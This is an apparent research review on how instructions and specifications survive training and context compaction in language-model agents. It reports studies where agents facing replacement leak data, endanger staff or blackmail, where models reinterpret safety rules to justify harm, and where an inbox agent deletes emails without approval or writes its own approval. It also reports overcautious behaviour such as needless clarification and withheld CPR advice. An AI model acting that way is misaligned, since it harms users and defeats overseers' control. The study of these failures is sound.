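The refined version discarded weak principles early and used a model to rewrite borderline ones, based on examples where they had failed. Even then, the two executors disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Individual principles were also ambiguous. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72–73% of the time. A single model's judgements matched across repeated runs about 80% of the time.

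### Why accurate principles may not be the judges' reasons

Different principles can predict the same choices. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on 5,115 labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1% of the pairs and predicted the judge's choice in 57.1% of those. Few judges can have wanted overly long answers, but they may have wanted complete ones, which tend to be longer. The two explanations predict different choices only in cases such as a padded answer that says little. Likewise, "wait for approval" and "prefer a neat list" both explain the judge's choice in the inbox example, but an agent that learned the second could delete everything and then present a neat list of what it had deleted.

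The executor can also make a poor list of principles look good. Clifford and colleagues argue that a language model given vague principles fills in missing criteria and settles conflicts according to its own preferences. Some of the accuracy then comes from the model rather than the list. Their results support this, since the language model's advantage over their other executor nearly vanished once the principles were clearer.

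People's accounts of their own choices are unreliable, so asking judges for their reasons may not recover what the labels leave out. Wu had 50 participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify each choice. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

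A fluent reason collected after a choice may therefore not be the reason the participant made it. The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Some justifications matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. The page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again.

### What averaging can repair

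Pooling labels has a real benefit that the losses described so far can obscure: it removes mistakes. Suppose each judge accidentally clicks on the wrong answer with probability ε. If a share P of judges prefer a to b, the share of labels favouring a is

(1 − 2ε)P + ε

As long as ε is below one half, this shrinks every lead but leaves the Borda order unchanged. With ε = 0.2, the three scores in the earlier example become 1.12 for A, 1.24 for B and 0.64 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit, so leaving that context out of the labels does not distort the ranking.

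In Wu's experiments with two small reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base and Gemma-2-2B, randomly reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 30% of the labels did little damage if they came from the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, but nearly destroyed the signal if they came from the pairs closest in quality. People probably make more of their mistakes on close pairs too, so tests with random errors may overstate how well reward models tolerate human mistakes.

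Averaging also fails when errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent judges from two datasets of human feedback. The majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency should have largely cancelled out, although having fewer judges can also change a narrow majority by chance.

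A developer also cannot solve the problem by keeping only consistent judges. A judge who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and more labels from that judge will only reinforce that reading.

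## What survives when a written instruction is trained into a model?

A preference label leaves out the judge's reason, and asking for the reason afterwards may not recover it. A developer that already knows how its model should behave can instead describe that behaviour in writing, with or without reasons, and train the model on the text. What the model learns is then stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It takes up no room in the context window and can't be lost when the context is summarised. But nobody can read the rule back out of the weights, so developers find out what the model learned mostly by testing its behaviour.

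### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation is the most direct method of training an instruction into a model. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the instruction in its prompt. Another, the student, gets the same requests without the instruction, and training adjusts its weights until it responds as the teacher does. This is useful to companies because a long system prompt takes computing time to process on every request.

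Researchers measure the gap between teacher and student with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [ P(w) ÷ Q(w) ]

P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token w. The divergence is zero when they agree completely. In standard context distillation, P is the teacher, Q is the student, and the training text comes from the teacher. If c is the instruction, x a request and y a response, the aim is to

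minimise KL( teacher(y | x, c) ‖ student(y | x) )

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, published in February, reverse both choices. The student writes the response, and training compares the two models at every token of it, with the student in the role of P:

minimise the average of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y before t) )

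Here |y| is the length of the response, and "y before t" is the part the student has written so far.

The direction of the comparison matters for prohibitions. Suppose the teacher, an email agent with the approval rule in its prompt, starts its next action with "list" 99% of the time and "delete" 1% of the time. The student, which doesn't have the rule in its prompt, chooses "list" 40% of the time and "delete" 60%. The divergence is 1.24 bits in the standard direction and 3.02 bits in reverse. The reverse figure is higher because it weights each word by how often the student uses it, and this student often chooses a word that the teacher almost never would. Even so, a student that chose "delete" 10% of the time would have a reverse divergence of only 0.21 bits. The formula also averages over the whole response, so a long, otherwise faultless answer would dilute the error further.

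Training on the student's own text also teaches it what to do after a mistake. A teacher with the approval rule in its context rarely starts deleting, so its transcripts contain few examples of an agent that has begun to delete and should stop. A student that trains on its own attempts will make that mistake and learn how the teacher would continue from there.

Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts into models for two tasks, answering medical exam questions and recognising harmful text. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it. After distillation, it scored 75.2% without the prompt when trained by the standard method and 76.7% when trained by the on-policy method. The four scores ranked in the same order for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

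A student that outscores the prompted model has learned something besides the prompt. It trained on 50 batches of 128 responses to questions of the same kind, and that practice alone may have raised its scores, so they don't measure how much of the prompt survived. The medical prompt is also meant to produce better answers, whereas a rule such as "wait for approval" requires a model to hold back from something it would otherwise do. The tests included no rule of that kind.

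The teacher also has to stay fixed. When Ye and colleagues updated teacher and student together, the student's target changed as it trained, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 50.0% on the medical questions, compared with 56.8% when it learned from a frozen copy.

### Guessing the questions in advance

Ordinary distillation needs a separate training run for every new text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network that reads a text once and produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the main model's weights. Producing the adapter takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a reading test, Google's gemma-2-2b using the adapter instead of the passage achieved 82.5% of its score with the passage in view. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting words, had to keep about 40% of the passage's length to do as well.

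Ordinary distillation, which they tested for comparison, shares a problem with compaction, because the later question isn't known in advance. On 100 SQuAD passages, distilling on the question the model would face preserved 98.8% of the score. Distilling on 20 questions that another model made up about the passage preserved 50.6%, and 100 such questions preserved 65.0%, after more than ten minutes of training per passage. Anyone who distils the approval rule into an email agent must likewise guess which requests will test the rule. The second network preserved 86.6%, more than distillation on made-up questions did, probably because it had trained on questions about millions of other texts.

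Charakorn and colleagues call safety prompts prime candidates for storage in a model's weights, but their tests mostly concern facts. One test comes closer to storing what a user wants, because it put the question in the weights and left the passage in the prompt. The model's recall of the correct answer's words was 0.587, compared with 0.185 for a model that saw no passage. Its precision was only 0.044, because it gave the answer within a long response. With both question and passage in the prompt, recall and precision were each close to 0.88. The result is better than one might expect, since the network had trained only on documents, but an agent that retained its instruction this poorly would not be much use.

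### When the prompt comes back

If a model has absorbed an instruction completely, showing it the instruction again should change nothing. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on 14 combinations of model and task, using the on-policy method. In eight of them, restoring the original prompt lowered the score and turned many right answers into wrong ones. The table shows results for four of the question-answering combinations, in per cent.

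| Model and task | Before training: no prompt | Before: with prompt | After training: no prompt | After: prompt restored | Right answers that the restored prompt overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful text | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |

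In the first row, the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 13 points but lowered the trained model's score by nearly ten. This can happen because the training objective covers only the responses that the student gives without the prompt, so training can change the student's reaction to the prompt in any direction.

Dividing the gain from training in these figures by the gain from the prompt alone gives a rough estimate of retention. The four combinations in the table kept between 75% and 112% of the prompt's benefit. For Llama-3.1-8B on harmful text, where the prompt had added only 3.4 points, the figure was 35%. These results are less favourable than those of Ye and colleagues, whose student models always beat the prompted model. The two studies used different prompts. Wang and colleagues also averaged the last three saved versions of each model, whereas Ye and colleagues, in their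 maths and game experiments, picked the version with the highest test score.

Wang and colleagues report even larger harm in simple text games, but chance explains part of it. On Frozen Lake, where a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, one model lost 41.2% of the games it had won without the hints once they were restored. The model played each game only once per condition, with some randomness in its moves, and it lost 47.4% of all games with the hints. A similar share of its wins would therefore have become losses even if the two sets of results were unrelated. The drop in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence of harm.

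The paper's remedy is an extra training penalty when the student's answers with and without the prompt diverge. It reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. The penalty can also suppress the benefit of a prompt that is still useful. A small model that had learned Frozen Lake from a larger one won 86.5% of its games with the hints restored and 73.4% without them. When trained with the penalty, it won only 70.1% with the hints. Each combination had a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

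Putting a text back in the prompt after training it into the model is not always harmful. Charakorn and colleagues found that gemma-2-2b did slightly better on two sets of long documents when it had a document in its weights and a shortened version in its prompt. But if an operator keeps an old system prompt as a precaution after the developer has trained the same content into the model, the model could behave worse than it would with no prompt.

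### Teaching a specification by example

A developer's specification for a model is far longer than most system prompts and has to apply to situations its writers did not foresee. Examples are OpenAI's public Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers usually train a model on such a document by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant follows the document. Like a short prompt, a set of demonstrations can be consistent with several different intentions.

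*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example using chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they have opinions about cheese. The chats alone do not determine which of these a model should learn.

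The researchers wrote two specifications, one attributing the preferences to affordability and the other to a fondness for America. For each specification, they generated varied documents discussing it and trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on them. They call this step midtraining because it comes between pre-training, the first and longest stage, and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on the same cheese chats.

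The two models generalised differently from the chats. The first preferred the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects had come up in the fine-tuning. Models trained on the documents and on ordinary chats without the cheese showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats.

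This fits the data processing inequality. The cheese chats contained no information about which value their writers had in mind, so training on them could not have conveyed it. The documents gave the model a separate source of information about the writers' intent, much as giving a later stage of a pipeline the original problem helps it.

### A more realistic test

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, reads in its messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers, without tools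 or long email threads.

Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, which trains a model on answers that include written reasoning about the specification. Its fine-tuning stage, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on answers without reasoning also did better than fine-tuning on answers with reasoning but no midtraining.

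The test took a different form from the training but covered the same subject, since the specification dealt with the temptation that the test presents. It is less clear how well midtraining would teach a model to apply a specification in situations the writers had not considered.

The advantage of midtraining also shrinks with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. Midtraining gave better results at every size, and fine-tuning alone needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to match it. But with the largest sets of examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining. Either midtraining adds little once a developer has enough good examples, or the test had become too easy to show a difference. This matters a lot for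 large companies, which can afford many examples.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Midtraining also lets researchers compare ways of writing a specification. Some argue for explaining the reason for each rule, because a model can then work out what to do in cases the rule does not mention. Others worry that values are vague enough to justify almost anything, and argue that a longer list of explicit rules leaves less room for error.

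Li and colleagues wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained the two Qwen models on equal amounts of text from each specification. The models took fewer harmful actions when trained on either longer version than on the rules alone, so extra detail helped whether or not it consisted of reasons.

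Reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule so that it appears to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

When a rule comes without a reason, the model has to supply its own, and under pressure it may choose a convenient one. Yue's instruction to her email agent had the same weakness because it gave no reason.

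Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found a larger effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) when they put the reasons into the demonstrations. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an opportunity to cheat or do harm. The tests presented very similar opportunities, yet the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to explain its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, even though the assistant behaved no better in them than in the old ones.

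Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma matched the result of roughly 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. The assistant itself is never tempted in the advice conversations. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

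These comparisons varied more than whether reasons were given. The extra instructions also told the assistant to be transparent and to leave important decisions to people, and the rewritten answers may simply have been better. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, shows why it matters to separate the effect of reasons from the effects of these other changes. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths answers that put the final result in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to non-maths questions, such as what gift to buy.

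| What came before each boxed answer in training | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

Stating the policy worked best, but a sentence unrelated to boxes had more than half the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. The stated "reason" is also only a general rule, without a justification. The experiment therefore supports spelling out how far a behaviour should extend, but it is also a warning that an added explanation can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

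### When the documents make little difference

Two months before these papers, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a discouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same quantity of documents about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then went through training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

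On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chats, the model trained on documents about good behaviour and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the topic of safe behaviour more prominent.

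This contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios that another research group had written about AI in general. They did not explain what OpenAI wanted from this model, and OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own specification among the options it had not tried. OpenAI also did not follow the documents with demonstrations to connect them to the model's conduct, whereas in the cheese experiment documents and demonstrations together worked better than documents alone.

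Fiction alone does not explain the difference, though. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with invented stories about admirable AI systems, and the rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%. The effect persisted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, but that training used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's later training rewarded only correct solutions. The two results are compatible if midtraining creates a tendency that later training can either strengthen or overwhelm. Settling this would require testing the same documents with both kinds of later training, which nobody has yet done.

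### Reciting a specification and following it

A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied these methods to Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model. The researchers used a short list of desirable traits to generate documents about a Gemini that has them and chats in which the assistant shows them. The chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents on most.

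When asked to name important principles for dealing with people, early versions of the midtrained model gave answers that matched the list of traits, but they did not reliably act on them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues saw a milder form of this gap. Across their experimental models, knowledge of the constitution correlated closely with better behaviour, which argues against mere memorisation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. Testing a model only by asking about its rules will therefore overstate how far it has adopted them.

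The Gemini team also saw a model generalise a lesson too broadly. They wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and trained it on chats where it did so. It then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each chat was reasonable, but all of them contained an ambiguous request, so "always ask" fitted the data as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Similarly, an email agent trained to wait for approval using only cases where approval was necessary could learn to wait when it doesn't need to.

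The team's best list of traits included explanations of how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to apply them. They suspect that these explanations helped, but did not test them separately. They also spent weeks on midtraining without any benefit, and often found that it damaged the model's other abilities. Other groups that report positive results may also have had earlier failures that they did not describe in their papers.

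### Training that comes afterwards

Models are usually changed again after fine-tuning, as developers add new skills and customers adapt them to their own needs. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released, one with midtraining and one with only fine-tuning. They trained both on harmless general questions, with answers from Qwen3-32B itself.

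This extra training didn't argue for harmful behaviour, but it still weakened what the models had learned. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on two of the email-agent scenarios, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the gap is wide. This gap gives developers a reason to use midtraining even if they have enough examples to do without it at first.

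The same paper found that the original fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Claude had written the training answers, and de la Fuente and Conmy attribute the drop to training Qwen to imitate another model's way of reasoning. Mixing in answers that Qwen had written to unrelated questions restored most of the lost ability and kept the rate of harmful actions low, but only if they were included from the start. When the researchers added them afterwards, the ability returned but the effect of the safety training weakened.

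### Checking models against their specifications

The experiments so far measured one trait at a time. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whole specifications. They split three published documents into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to generate test prompts, and kept 20 for each statement. Sixteen models from six companies answered the prompts, and judge models graded whether each answer complied with the statement.

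Their main measure tests for a minimum of consistency, which is whether a company's model satisfies the company's own specification when judged by another copy of the model. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The researchers deliberately chose prompts with a range of difficulty, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Google's figure is also hard to interpret because its specification was a list of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and the Gemini models in the test may never have been trained on it.

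High compliance does not prove that a specification survived training, either. Anthropic's models did better overall on OpenAI's specification than OpenAI's own models, although Anthropic had no reason to train on it. Much of any specification describes conduct that all the large developers want. Measuring what training on the document contributed would require a similar model that had never trained on it, just as a test of compaction requires a session without the instruction.

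Judges can also reject good answers. Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice and avoid instructions that could injure someone if carried out badly. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's wording and the judges, who applied it literally even though this went against its purpose. If a developer used such verdicts as rewards in training, the model would learn to withhold CPR instructions.

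In March 2026, OpenAI published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 short test conversations to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a seven-point scale, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
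| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The older models had trained on earlier versions of the document, so part of the rise in scores comes from changes to the document. The model that did the grading scored highest, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Scores did not improve after GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts were simple, with no tricks, and the suite did not cover tool use, where a lost constraint does the most damage.

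In theory, the grader should have needed only the Model Spec, but it was more accurate when each conversation came with a short note on what compliance meant in that case. In one conversation, a developer has set up a bot that always replies with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe plan to use such notes to find out where their models misread the document without help. That would distinguish a model that misunderstands a rule from one that understands it but doesn't follow it, which the overall percentages cannot do.

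Companies do not have to publish any of this. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that they should report how they train and test for adherence to the document and how closely their models follow it.

### Specifications that give reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with a constitution that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary by an OpenAI researcher, likens the constitution to a letter of advice from Anthropic to Claude.

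OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. A new subsection describes how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people mean.

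One drawback of explanations is that they leave more to the model's judgement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier constitution for leaving Claude to balance competing principles, without settling what it should do when they conflict. The same difficulty arises when researchers extract principles from preference labels and have to combine them. Reasons can narrow the range of acceptable answers, but two careful readers may still weigh those reasons differently.

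The new documents also depend on training methods still under development. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and that it is exploring new ways to make the principles part of their behaviour.

The choice of examples may matter as much as the reasons. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), his main new criticism was that in many of the added examples, several considerations already lead to the same answer, so the examples do not show what to do in a difficult case. Such examples have the same defect as the cheese chats, because a model can get them right for any of several reasons. An example would be more useful if the candidate principles led to different answers, as when an email agent could finish a harmless clean-up at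 once but has been told to wait.

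## What does summarising a long session leave out?

A rule that a user types into a conversation can disappear when a summary replaces the conversation, unlike a rule that a developer has trained into the model's weights. The mistakes language models make when summarising ordinary text are a useful guide to what a summary might omit, because researchers can check each summary against a fixed original.

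### Lost qualifiers in scientific summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary could turn a finding about a study's participants into a claim about everyone like them, change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation.

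In one case, the original conclusion was that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

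The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion. It shows how many more summaries than abstracts had one under each of three requests.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

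Every model here except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Across all the summaries, the request raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an effect similar to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also did worse when told to work step by step, a request that does not mention inaccuracy.

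The percentages probably overstate the harm. Recommendations and claims about whole categories are normally in the present tense too, and in the detailed counts for the older models, the number of summaries that became broader always equals the number that moved from past to present tense. The percentages therefore largely count changes of tense, some of which are minor. For example, one abstract said that coffee did not increase a type of irregular heartbeat, and the summary said that it "does not".

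Human experts made fewer such changes. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

A qualifier limits a finding much as a constraint limits a task, and a summary that drops either still reads well.

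### How compaction works

Compaction has four steps. It starts when the session's history H reaches a set fraction α of the context window L:

length of H ≥ α × L

If the window is 128,000 tokens and α is 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Many programs wait until the window is 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues.

The program then sends the history to a model, followed by a summarising prompt. Wang and colleagues compared two such prompts. Anthropic's prompt explains that the summary will replace the history and asks for anything that would help the work continue, such as "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The other prompt comes from the software Pi, and OpenClaw uses it too. It sets out a template with headings for the goal, progress, decisions and next steps, and one for constraints and preferences.

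The program then replaces the history with the summary. In these tests, open models reduced sessions of 100,000 tokens to summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens. On average, the history was 182 times as long as its summary.

Finally, the agent continues with the system prompt, the summary and the next message. Some programs also keep the latest messages unchanged. The system prompt usually escapes compaction, so where a rule is placed can determine whether it is at risk. Chen tested this with three models and five company rules. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory.

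### Why progress survives better than rules

Summaries first lose the rules about how an agent should do its work. Salle and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can continue without such a rule but not without the goal, so a summary meant to keep the work going has less need to include the rule.

A session also contains far more evidence of its goal than of its rules. Nearly every action in an inbox clean-up shows that the agent is cleaning up an inbox, but the user may state the approval rule only once. Obeying a prohibition leaves even less evidence. A summary will probably list a search box the user asked for as finished work, but an agent that leaves the payment code alone, as instructed, has done nothing that a progress report would mention.

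Salle and colleagues' study of real coding sessions fits this explanation. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of people's work with coding agents, and contained 269 constraints. The summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. Yue's request for approval is an instruction about how to work.

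A better summarising prompt reduces the loss of rules but doesn't prevent it. Salle and colleagues' benchmarks used a prompt with an instruction to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the summaries still dropped rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In long chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. The original prompt therefore caused some of the loss, but both models still lost most of the rules when told to keep them.

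Summarising can also lose facts. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary 37 times shorter and then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%. The summary had room for only about 55 facts at their original length, so many of the correct answers probably came from patterns in the data or from what Claude already knew.

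Claude admitted that it didn't know only because someone asked about a particular drug. Nobody asks an email agent whether it was once given a rule about approval, so the loss of that rule can go unnoticed.

### The inbox experiment

For their version of Yue's inbox task, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what it would delete, but not to act until told to. Nothing in the software prevented deletion. The context was compacted once, when it passed 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. After that, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

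| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The hundred sessions are not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to compaction, then continued each from its summary with five different phrases. The zero in the first row therefore represents 20 separate histories. They also report that 25 of the 100 sessions kept the rule, so five of the 20 summaries kept it. The result is still clear, because the agent behaved well in all 20 histories and the user had also told it to keep going before compaction.

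The last row is harder to explain by omission alone. The user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, yet deletions occurred in 13 sessions. In one, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Repeating the rule does not correct that change, so an agent may be left with a task that conflicts with the rule.

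### How often rules survive in longer tests

The inbox test used one rule and one model. Wang and colleagues published a larger study in August 2026. They put 15 rules, one at a time, into the first message of 50 long sessions of each of three types. The rules ranged from asking before sending email to giving measurements in metric units, and each began with "For the rest of this session". The table shows the percentage of summaries that kept the rule. Sessions were about 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and about 100,000 for the other models.

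| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline average retention of 17% includes two methods that do not write summaries. One keeps only the five latest turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, compresses text by deleting words. Both lost almost every rule. Without these two methods, average retention is about 9% for the open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini.

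GPT-5.4-mini's results with the Pi prompt range from 98.0% in research sessions to 6.7% in chats. The research sessions contain only one or two messages from the user, so a summariser has little to search when it fills in the constraints heading. To make the chats long enough, Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics into each 100,000-token session. A summariser might reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied by the last. The researchers acknowledge that this lack of coherence may have lowered retention.

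A test on natural sessions avoids this problem. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints from GitHub issues. Simply keeping the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. The test included only open models, and GPT-5.4-mini might have done better.

### Length, position and wording

Retention falls as the session grows, mainly because the summary barely grows with it. On tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. When Wang and colleagues increased the length to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed nearly the same size. With Anthropic's prompt, for example, gpt-oss-120b's summaries grew only from 672 tokens to 857.

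The rule's position matters too, as these figures for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt show.

| Where the user states the rule | 50,000-token session | 100,000-token session |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle of the session | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

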